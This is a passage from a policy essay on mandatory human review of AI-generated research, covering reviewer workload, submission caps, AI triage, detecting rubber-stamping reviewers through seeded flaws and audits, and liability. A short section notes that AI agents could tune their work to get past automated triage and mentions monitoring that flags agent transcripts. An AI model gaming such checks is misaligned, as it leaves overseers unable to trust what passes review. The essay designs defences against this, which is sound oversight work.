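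OpenAI's published measures include staff productivity, the speed of experiments, and how often agents succeed or need human intervention, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The intervention rate comes closest to measuring review, but a researcher can restart a failed run without understanding it. Neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger a limit. Bodkin and colleagues also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who says staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what GPT-6 Astra produces, although people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

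A study of a software company gives better evidence of what happens when reviewers get more work than they can handle. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company met the goal in the tenth month.

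By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. If a pull request needs review time in proportion to its length, the load on each reviewer rose about 3.6 times (3.1 × 61/35 ÷ 1.5). Measured by the number of pull requests alone, it only about doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

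Quality did not visibly collapse. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers opened no more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and don't show whether the code became harder to maintain. Still, a critic of hearings could fairly argue that much of the lost review had been unnecessary.

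The company is only one case, it promoted AI unusually hard, and most of its changes were probably easier to undo than a drug trial. Its process does not appear to have stopped unreviewed work from going ahead, as a hearing rule would. But a hearing rule alone would not prevent silent approvals, which absorbed most of the added load. The pressure is not unique to this company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review AI-written pull requests, and most respondents also reported higher volume and low-effort submissions from newcomers.

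The longest record comes from arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Submissions therefore grew by about 10 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, and by about 40 percent a year between 2024 and 2026. Submissions to its AI section grew more than sixfold in the last two years (The Insider, 2026). Spare capacity of 50 percent would last about 14 months at the overall rate, but less than six months at the AI section's rate. arXiv's moderators do much less than a hearing would, because they check whether a paper is suitable for the site and don't carry out peer review. These figures therefore measure growth in *V* but can't be used to estimate *L*.

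In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito cites a trade publication that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month doesn't establish a growth rate, and applicants may have had other reasons to file at the end of the year. But the surge shows that filings can jump much faster than an office can train examiners.

### Holding fewer hearings

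Narrowing the law's coverage reduces the load, but most of the savings come from reviewing dangerous work less strictly. Dropping the low-tier sample would save the laboratory only 70 hours a month, while moving ten high-tier contributions to the medium tier would save 540. An overloaded regulator would therefore be tempted to reclassify dangerous work, and submitters would encourage it. The tier definitions should not depend on the length of the queue.

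Sampling could extend to the medium tier. If reviewers examined a random fifth of it, the laboratory would need 34 reviewers instead of 46. But the other 200 contributions would go into use without a hearing, and a submitter might put forward work it knew to be weak in the hope that it wouldn't be sampled. Bodkin and colleagues recommend sampling for comprehension audits because a sample can reveal a systematic failure with modest resources. A hearing, however, has to stop individual flaws, and a random fifth would miss most of them. Sampling is therefore acceptable only for work that staff can undo, and if reviewers find a problem, the laboratory should recall similar contributions.

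A regulator could also approve a method once instead of reviewing each result it produces. Suppose 200 of the medium-tier contributions come from ten routine procedures, such as retuning a data filter within fixed limits. Reviewers could spend 60 hours on each procedure, then examine a tenth of its results. After the initial 600 hours, reviewing the medium tier would take 420 hours a month instead of 1,500.

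If reviewers miss a flaw in the method, however, it can affect every result, and submitters will claim that new kinds of work fall under an old approval. The approval should fix the permitted data, settings and tests, and it should expire. Naito's design instead requires a separate certification for each submission beyond the ordinary limits, because AI could otherwise produce extra submissions at almost no cost. This is a strong objection to approving a method once when an agent chooses its own questions, but a weaker one when the agent can only adjust a filter within a narrow range. Drug manufacturers validate the process and also have someone approve each batch.

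### Limits, fees and waiting

Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, controls how quickly work reaches reviewers. Nobody judges the content of a submission when it enters, because an AI judge could be wrong and a human judge would use up the time the system is meant to protect.

After an identity check, each submitter gets an allowance of ordinary submissions per period. Any submission beyond the allowance, or above a threshold on the count-based complexity score, incurs an extra cost before it can join the queue. Reviewers take submissions in order until they reach a cap on their total time, such as 100 hours a week. The remaining submissions wait until the next period.

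The cap protects reviewers from overwork but can leave submitters in a queue that keeps growing. The example laboratory's 46 reviewers can work 4,600 hours a month. If volume rises by 10 percent, to 5,027 hours a month, the backlog will grow by 427 hours each month. If volume rose eightfold, the backlog would reach nearly 32,000 hours after one month, and the last contribution in line would wait about seven months.

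A shared queue would also encourage flooding. A large developer could file hundreds of minor contributions early and leave a smaller competitor waiting behind them. Giving each submitter a separate allotment would prevent this and make submitters decide which of their contributions most deserve a hearing.

A hearing rule should set allowances for whole organisations, including their subsidiaries, rather than for individuals. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two new submissions a month, a limit Boboris calls a "stopgap". A paper counts only against the person who uploads it, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns. Under the same rule, the example laboratory could file all 1,000 of its contributions if it had 500 employees to submit two each.

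Limits on the number of submissions also encourage larger ones. Naito accepts that the number of submissions could stay constant while each takes longer to review, so that the load still exceeds capacity. Allotting reviewer hours would be better than allotting hearings, because submitters would gain nothing by splitting or bundling their work. It would still depend on honest estimates of the hours each contribution needs.

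Fees favour rich submitters. At an assumed $200 an hour, a high-tier hearing would cost $12,000, and the laboratory's full monthly bill would be about $914,000. A leading AI developer could easily afford the monthly bill, but a university group might not be able to afford one high-tier hearing. Naito rejects letting submitters pay to exceed the allowance because a fee high enough to restrain a wealthy company would exclude many others.

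But he considers fees mainly as a way to discourage submissions. A fee that covers the cost of the hearing also pays for reviewers, so capacity can rise with demand as long as there are qualified people to hire. The statute could reduce the fee for universities and small firms, although large companies might then use small ones as fronts.

Naito's alternative is to make people wait in person. The office would check each person's identity and have them wait there for, say, two hours for each extra submission, or sixteen hours for one that scores eight times the threshold. A computer can't copy a person's time, so the total time spent waiting rises with every submission. He offers this only to show that a system could meet his requirements, and doesn't recommend it, because it would be hardest on disabled people, those who live far away and people in poor countries.

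A waiting requirement would also barely affect a commercial laboratory. If all 1,000 contributions needed two hours of waiting, a company could hire people at $30 an hour to wait for them, for a total of $60,000 a month. In Naito's example, where waiting time is worth 30 an hour, it would take a base wait of more than 166 hours to discourage a submission that is at twice the threshold and worth 10,000 to its owner. Waiting deters bulk submissions of little value, but the hearings that matter most are for a few very valuable ones.

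### Letting AI choose what people read

AI triage is already used for a related task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The system looks for dangerous behaviour by agents rather than flawed experiments, and the figures don't show how many of the other transcripts a person should have read.

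Suppose five of the laboratory's 250 medium-tier contributions contain a harmful flaw. If people read all 250 and catch 30 percent of the flaws, they will stop an average of 1.5 flawed contributions. Now suppose an AI system sends them only 50 contributions, which include an average of 3.5 of the five flawed ones. At the same catch rate, they will stop about one. To do as well as before, they would have to catch 43 percent of the flaws, which is plausible if they spend some of the 1,200 hours saved on closer examination.

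Submitters could also tune their work to get past triage. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (Salatino, Scherp and colleagues, 2026) points out that authors can use AI review tools at any stage of writing, and reports that one Stanford tool processed more than 20,000 papers in its first week. Agents could use triage tools in the same way, so people should examine a random share of what the AI system clears. The triage tool should have no power to approve anything, and should only decide how soon or how closely people look at the rest.

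### Naito's simulation

Naito tested his proposal on 100,000 sets of randomly chosen assumptions. He compared three strategies: strengthening supervision alone, adding a limit on submissions for each verified person, and adding both the limit and the complexity score. In the median case, load overtook capacity in year 5 under each of the first two strategies and in year 8 under the third. The third strategy kept load within capacity for longer than supervision alone in 91.2 percent of the sets.

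That percentage depends on the assumptions Naito chose and doesn't estimate the chance that his design would work. He assumed that the score would at first suppress 50 to 95 percent of the load and that this effect would take 5 to 50 years to fade. Nobody has tried the design, so neither range is based on data. When he set the suppression to 50 percent and the fading time to five years, supervision alone lasted longer in 31.4 percent of the draws and the combined strategy in 19.9 percent, with ties in the rest. He acknowledges that applicants might learn to beat the score within one or two years.

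The growth rates are also uncertain. Naito assumed that volume grows 10 to 27 percent a year, based on a study in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 percent. Those were one-time increases, so to convert them to yearly growth he had to guess how fast other authors would adopt the models. He had no direct evidence that the load per submission is growing. If it isn't, limiting submissions is enough to keep load within capacity for all 30 years of the simulation.

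Naito also chose generous starting conditions. He assumed that institutions begin by using between 10 and 50 percent of their capacity, but an institution with capacity at 1.5 times load is already using 67 percent. The model advances in one-year steps, which are too coarse for load that overtakes capacity within months. It also doesn't account for submitters packing more material into each submission, which would weaken his proposal, or for overloaded reviewers catching fewer errors, which would weaken supervision alone.

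The limit on submissions is the most convincing part. When volume grows by 50 to 100 percent a year and running the limit takes nothing away from supervision, the limit delays the shortage longer than supervision alone in about 80 percent of the draws, with a median gain of three years. But even the full design only delays the shortage. By year 10 of the median case, half of all demand exceeds capacity under the combined strategy, compared with 82 percent under supervision alone. By year 20, the figure is over 90 percent whatever the institution does.

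### When delay has value

A long queue can make a hearing not worth holding. If one contribution in fifty has a harmful flaw, as assumed earlier, and reviewers catch 30 percent of those flaws, a hearing prevents harm 0.6 percent of the time. For a contribution that would produce a steady benefit each month, a one-week wait is worthwhile only if the average flaw would do more harm than about 3.2 years of that benefit could offset. For a seven-month wait, the harm would have to exceed nearly a century of benefit, even before counting reviewers' time. A hospital treatment might justify a one-week wait but would rarely justify a seven-month one.

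Some people would count the delay as a benefit when the research builds more powerful AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted companies to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

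Capping the number of hearings would slow AI development to a speed at which people can still examine the research, and lawmakers would not first have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. A compulsory rule would also help with a problem described in *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper that Clark discusses in *Import AI 468*. In the paper's model of two rival firms, good monitoring makes each firm want to stop second, after it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If trust between them is low, they race until disaster. A law would bind both firms at once if they were in the same country, but it would not bind a rival abroad. Real firms may also behave differently from those in the model.

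However, a shortage of reviewers is a poor way to slow AI development, because it would delay research on making AI safer along with research on making it more powerful. The pace would also depend on how many people the regulator employed, and a government that wanted faster progress could shorten the hearings without admitting a change of policy. A legislature that wants slower AI development should set the pace openly, for instance by limiting the size of training runs, and should keep medical research in a separate queue with enough reviewers to clear it.

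## Detecting reviewers who approve without checking

Enough time and reviewers make careful review possible but don't guarantee it. A careless reviewer's signed record may look just like a diligent one's. A regulator can look for rubber-stamping by examining reviewers' records, using second reviews and audits, and planting flaws in the research they review, but every method will sometimes flag honest reviewers.

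### Why reviewers stop looking

The most innocent cause is that flaws are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

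Research reviewers would also face rare targets. But they spend hours on each contribution instead of seconds, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with research, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

The effect is also hard to reduce. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. The only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets were frequent and searchers got feedback, and it also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Slowing responses didn't help, which is another reason not to rely on a minimum review time.

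Pressure to release work makes the problem worse, because a team waiting for permission will complain about a slow reviewer but not about a fast approval. Reviewers also get no reward for refusing. They have to write detailed reasons and face annoyed colleagues, and if a refusal prevents harm, nobody sees that it did.

Rewards might help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets better when different targets carried different rewards, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A bonus for every refusal would encourage reviewers to invent objections. A bonus for catching a planted flaw is safer because the regulator knows the flaw is real. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more, so the prospect of an audit may also lead reviewers to check more.

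Reviewers can also hand the work to another AI system. In late 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 paper and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, then analysed all 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimates that AI wrote 15,899 of the reviews entirely and contributed to more than half. ICLR let reviewers use AI to improve spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review could breach the conference's ethics code.

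False alarms probably account for few of those 15,899 reviews. In Pangram's test on ICLR 2022 reviews, the detector didn't mistake any human review for a fully AI-generated one, but the company was testing its own product. Even an accurate detector can't show whether a reviewer read the paper before asking AI to write the review. AI-written reviews gave higher scores, and Emi believes this is because reviewers delegated the judgement as well as the writing. That is plausible, but the scores could also be higher because lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI.

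Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's point that checking the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. A reviewer who delegates a hearing to an AI therefore saves time mainly by not checking the result.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

Many US states expect an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Drawing on internal records and interviews with former employees, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing rejections without opening the patients' files. Cigna's system, PXDX, compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. It sent the mismatches to the doctors, who rejected them in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said one former Cigna doctor. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims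 this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, saying it was not medically necessary. The Cigna doctor who signed the letter had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which at 1.2 seconds each is about 40 hours' work. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

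Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. But it didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had the right to refuse. Two Cigna members later sued in federal court in California, where state rules require a thorough, fair and objective review, according to The Hospitalist.

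Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, so it knew how fast they worked. Records of review time are useless if the only people who see them want the approvals, or in Cigna's case the denials, to go through quickly. A hearing statute should therefore require that the records be sent directly to the regulator.

Complaints won't reveal the problem either. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so the doctor who signed would never hear about most mistakes. A wrongful approval at a research hearing would draw even fewer complaints, because the submitter wanted the approval.

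### The fictitious medical trial

Investigators can also test reviewers by sending them something they should refuse, as in the undercover test of ethics boards mentioned earlier. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a medical device and a company to make it. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The company's only address was a mailbox, and its researcher had a made-up career and a forged medical licence. GAO sent three commercial ethics boards a vague plan for a human trial and a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device for sale.

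Coast IRB, a board in Colorado Springs, approved the trial 7–0. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board asked for a consent form in simpler language, but it didn't look for the device in the FDA's public database or ask for the animal studies that the plan mentioned. Of the other two boards, one asked for the animal results and the other wanted a diagram of the incisions. GAO's investigators lacked the expertise to fake these documents, so they withdrew. A member of one of the boards that refused called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

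Coast told Congress that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. It had asked for proof of the researcher's licence, and GAO had sent a forgery, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*. That is a fair defence for accepting the licence, which neither of the other boards questioned, but it doesn't excuse Coast's failure to ask for the animal data. According to Medical Device Daily, Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the inquiry, told the hearing that anyone at Coast who had tried to review the data would have found that it didn't exist.

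Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to admit no new participants to existing ones. It was overseeing about 300 studies, and the FDA had no specific knowledge that any of them lacked adequate protections, according to the agency's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that Coast soon announced it would close. GAO had picked boards with relatively light paperwork, so one bad approval in three doesn't show how common such failures were.

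GAO also set up its own ethics board, with no medical experts on it, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board plans for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries.

Coast's approval came after a full board meeting, a request for changes and a recorded vote, so the procedure would have looked respectable on paper. Unlike Coast, the boards that refused asked for evidence. A regulator would therefore learn more from a reviewer's requests for evidence than from the votes.

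### Thinner review of open-source AI code

Public software projects record who reviewed each change and what the reviewer wrote. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, which had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter studied. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, about the same as in 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when projects were weighted by their number of contributors. Human review fell most sharply for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, from about half of their work in early 2024 to 20 percent in June 2026. Among projects active throughout the study,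 the rate was still about 40 percent, so changes in the sample probably explain part of the fall.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The rate was 3.96 in early 2024, and by June 2026 it had fallen to 1.82 for work with no trace of AI and 1.44 for work with traces.

The decline in comments is only suggestive, partly because pull requests got longer. Judging by the monthly figures, the average reviewed request without traces of AI grew from about 370 changed lines to 600. Comments per request fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10, so comments per line fell by more than half. Reviewers may have skimmed the extra code, or much of it may have been in machine-generated files, which the study counted but nobody needed to read. Automated tools may also have caught small mistakes before a person looked.

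Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as a reason to look closer, not as proof. They also warn that public projects differ from private research at AI companies. In their invented example, a team's records look perfect, with a review for every pull request, but when questioned, the team doesn't know that its software can select an unfinished experiment as the best one.

### Signs in the records

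An unusually high approval rate seems the obvious warning sign, but it would accuse many honest reviewers. A reviewer who spends 100 hours a month on six-hour cases decides 200 contributions a year. If 2 percent are flawed and the reviewer catches 30 percent of the flaws, the chance of refusing nothing all year is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.3)²⁰⁰ ≈ 30 percent.

How often a reviewer asks for missing evidence is a better sign of real checking than how often they approve. Nearly a third of honest reviewers would approve everything, and a dishonest one could avoid suspicion by refusing something minor now and then. But reviewers can also fake requests for evidence by having AI write the questions. Emi reports that one ICLR author complained of receiving 40 AI-generated questions in a single review.

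The timing of approvals can reveal unchecked ones that an impossible-hours test would miss. Ten approvals within a minute look suspicious, as does an approval from someone who never opened the data. But a reviewer may check the cases carefully all week and enter the decisions together on Friday afternoon. In that case, the software's record of when the reviewer opened the files should clear them of suspicion.

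Software can also compare reviewers' written reasons with earlier ones to find copied text. It will flag honest reviewers who use standard wording for routine checks, and miss those who ask AI to rewrite the same empty paragraph for each case. An AI-text detector like Pangram's might catch the rewriting, but it could also flag a reviewer who did the analysis and had AI write it up. Checking specific details in the reasons, such as a recalculated error rate, against the data is more useful.

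Tracing defects found later back to the reviewers who approved the work won't reliably show who failed to check. With the workload above, a careful reviewer would see four flawed contributions a year and miss 2.8 of them on average, while a reviewer who read nothing would miss all four. That difference is too small to judge anyone on, and some of the flaws may not surface for years. Tracing defects is better for finding out which kinds of flaw hearings tend to miss.

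A blind second review, in which another person examines the contribution without knowing the first decision, has a similar weakness. If both reviewers catch 30 percent of flaws independently, the second would find a flaw in about one of every 240 contributions approved by a careful colleague, and in about one of every 170 approved by a colleague who read none of them. The two reviewers may also disagree for legitimate reasons, as the NeurIPS committees often did. The regulator should therefore compare their work more than their verdicts. If the second reviewer notes that the agent tried 40 data mixtures and the first never mentions it, the first may not have read the log.

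### Planting flaws

Real flaws are too rare to show which reviewers are checking, so the regulator can plant more of them with seeded tests. Many countries already require this at airports, where Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results are too low must take more training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

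Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60 percent of planted flaws and so has a 1 percent chance (0.4⁵) of missing five in a row. A careless reviewer examines only a fifth of the contributions, equally well, and approves the rest unread. That reviewer catches 12 percent of the flaws and has a 53 percent chance (0.88⁵) of missing five in a row. If ten reviewers out of 100 are careless, flagging everyone who misses five in a row will identify about five of them and wrongly flag about one careful reviewer.

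The test is much worse if the flaws are harder to find. At the 30 percent catch rate from the journal experiments, careful reviewers miss five flaws in a row 17 percent of the time. The test would then flag about 15 careful reviewers and seven careless ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Easier flaws better separate careful reviewers from those who skip most of their cases. Suppose careful reviewers catch 90 percent of these flaws, and the regulator flags anyone who catches fewer than three out of five. That rule flags 0.9 percent of careful reviewers and 96 percent of those who examine only a fifth of their cases. The regulator would first have to measure the catch rate of careful reviewers by testing the flaws on reviewers it had watched at work.

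Planted flaws that are easy to find can show whether a reviewer looked, but software may find them for a reviewer who doesn't look. The regulator also needs to plant subtle flaws to measure how well hearings work. Five easy and five subtle flaws a year would take 60 of a medium-tier reviewer's 1,200 hours, plus the effort of creating them.

Planted flaws may also make reviewers more alert, but probably only to similar flaws. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among shapes like the letter L. A tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of those Ts when the researchers added displays with a known target and gave feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. A regulator that planted mostly invented references would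 train reviewers to look for invented references, perhaps making them less likely to notice leaked test data.

The seeds worked mainly by making targets seem more common. In the version that scattered extra targets among the ordinary displays, the share with a target rose from 10 to 25 percent. Ten seeds a year would raise a reviewer's share of flawed contributions from 2 percent to less than 7 percent. Reaching 25 percent would take about 61 seeds and 366 hours of review. Announcing that seeds exist without revealing how many might be a less time-consuming approach.

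Seeding reviews with known cases doesn't replace a second reviewer for dangerous work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that seeding did not improve detection over having two people screen. Seeding is also common in airport screening, yet *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 95 percent among airport screeners.

GAO's experience shows that convincing fakes are hard to make, because a careful reviewer will ask for documents that don't exist. It would be easier to take a real contribution and change one thing, for example by leaking test answers into the training data. The regulator should use work from a different submitter, because the reviewer's usual submitter might warn them. For high-tier seeds, the regulator would also need people to play the team at the oral examination. The software must cancel any approval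 of a seed immediately so that nobody acts on it. The statute should expressly authorise the deception, because Coast called GAO's operation illegal.

### How many audits are enough

Random audits can reveal a widespread problem without a recheck of every approval. Let *f* be the share of approvals that would fail an audit. If the auditor chooses *n* of them at random and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To have a chance *c* of finding at least one failure, the auditor needs

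1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* ≥ *c*,

which gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

Bodkin and colleagues give the results for failure rates of 5, 10 and 25 percent. The same formula supplies the row for 1 percent.

| Share of approvals that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
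| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 6 percent of approvals would fail an audit, 45 audits would still find no failures about one time in sixteen. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, they need 91 audits instead of 45 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 5 percent.

The number of audits needed also depends on what counts as a failure. If an approval fails only when the auditor finds a harmful flaw, at most 2 percent will fail even for a reviewer who reads nothing. The regulator would need to audit at least 114 of that reviewer's approvals for a 90 percent chance of finding a failure.

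Checking whether the reviewer did the work takes far less effort. An inspector could pick three recent approvals at random and ask the reviewer, without AI and at short notice, what they examined and why it satisfied them. Someone who reads only a fifth of their cases should be unable to answer about 80 percent of the time. The chance that they read all three chosen cases is less than 1 percent. At an hour per case, an inspector would need 138 hours to question the example laboratory's 46 reviewers.

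Honest reviewers forget things, so one poor answer shouldn't count for much. If a careful reviewer fails 5 percent of these interviews, 14 percent of careful reviewers will fail at least one of three. Requiring two failures lowers that share to 0.7 percent and still catches about 90 percent of those who read only a fifth of their cases.

Suspicious records should lead to extra interviews, not to a finding of guilt. The regulator should report these interviews separately from the random ones, because a sample chosen for suspicion would exaggerate how common the problem is.

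### Whether detection answers the case against oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that people generally can't do what oversight mandates ask of them, such as recognising and correcting an algorithm's bad recommendations. A mandate can then legitimise a bad system, because officials can defend the system by pointing to the person overseeing it. That person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works.

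GAO's fake company gained false legitimacy from an official process. It obtained an assurance from the US health department that its research would follow ethical rules, then put the assurance number on its website. One of the boards that rejected the trial told GAO that the number had made the company more credible. Officials admitted to GAO that the assurance process was not a meaningful protection against manipulation.

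Seeded tests can supply some of the evidence Green wants. If each of the laboratory's 46 reviewers gets five hard seeds a year, the regulator will have 230 results. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the seeds, the margin of error is about six percentage points. That is precise enough to publish, and a legislature could bar reviewers from approving that kind of research if the catch rate falls below a set minimum. But the tests can't show how often reviewers miss a problem that no expert has thought of, because somebody has to know of a flaw to plant it.

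These methods could worsen the problem of blame that Green raises if the regulator used them only against individuals. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, but the company wrote the list, sent them the batches and tracked their speed. If several reviewers of one submitter's work fail their interviews, the regulator should first examine their workload and the files they received.

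None of these methods addresses Green's objection that the system itself may be bad. A hearing doesn't settle whether a laboratory should be building more powerful AI. A laboratory could pass every audit and then cite its honest hearings as a reason to let a dangerous project continue.

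## Penalties, appeals and urgent cases

A submitter might act on research without a hearing, or reviewers might approve research that later proves wrong. Skipping the hearing should be a breach even if the research is sound. A wrong approval may involve no breach, because even careful reviewers can miss flaws, but someone still has to pay for the harm. That could be the submitter, the reviewer, the body that appointed the reviewer or the developer of the AI system.

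### Who should answer for what

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the case of the immigration lawyers who cited nonexistent cases, the Ninth Circuit held that lawyers break its rules "at the point of signing and filing", not during research or drafting. Mike Sethi had signed briefs whose legal arguments came from unlicensed law graduates. The court rejected his excuses that he had left the checking to subordinates and that his firm prohibited AI. It also thought it irrelevant that real cases might have supported his arguments.

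A submitter would breach a hearing rule by using research without permission, regardless of how its agents had produced it. A company policy against unreviewed use would be no defence if staff ignored it, nor would later proof that the research was correct.

The submitter should normally pay for any harm as well, because it chose to use the research, profits from it and knows the most about it. Courts will enforce SB 574's duty to verify citations through section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which generally makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees. A similar clause would stop a laboratory from blaming one junior scientist and carrying on. Managers can also be personally liable, like the supervisor fined in *Hill v. Workday*, though Bloomberg Government describes such cases as rare.

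A submitter shouldn't be able to blame its agent either. AB 316, a California law signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (DLA Piper, 2025). Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that somebody else shared the fault. A laboratory could therefore seek a contribution from an outside AI developer that had hidden a known defect. Otherwise the submitter should bear the loss, because the developer has little control over how customers use their results.

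The appointing body is at fault if it assigned an unqualified reviewer, exceeded the workload cap or ignored repeated failures on seeded tests. The regulator can suspend a private body's accreditation. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on independent AI auditors, requires the state to develop procedures for this. The grounds listed in the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), include misrepresentation in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor records. Public bodies are harder to hold liable because governments are often immune from lawsuits, so the statute requiring hearings could compensate victims from the fund that pays reviewers.

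### The moral crumple zone

The reviewer is the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. But managers had ignored persistent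 trouble with the filters that clogged and started the accident, and designers had left the operators with misleading instruments. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the focus on them hid the mistakes of managers and designers.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that negligence law can do the same to people who oversee AI. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if they skip a precaution although

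*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Suppose rerunning an analysis takes five hours at $200 an hour, one contribution in fifty has a harmful flaw, and the rerun would catch a fifth of such flaws. The rerun costs $1,000 and prevents harm 0.4 percent of the time, so skipping it is negligent if the average flaw would cost more than $250,000.

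The formula isn't useful when a person can't do the check at all. Htin's example is a medical AI system that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. *B* then approaches infinity, so the doctor shouldn't be negligent. But Htin expects courts to reason backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have been careless. He points to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

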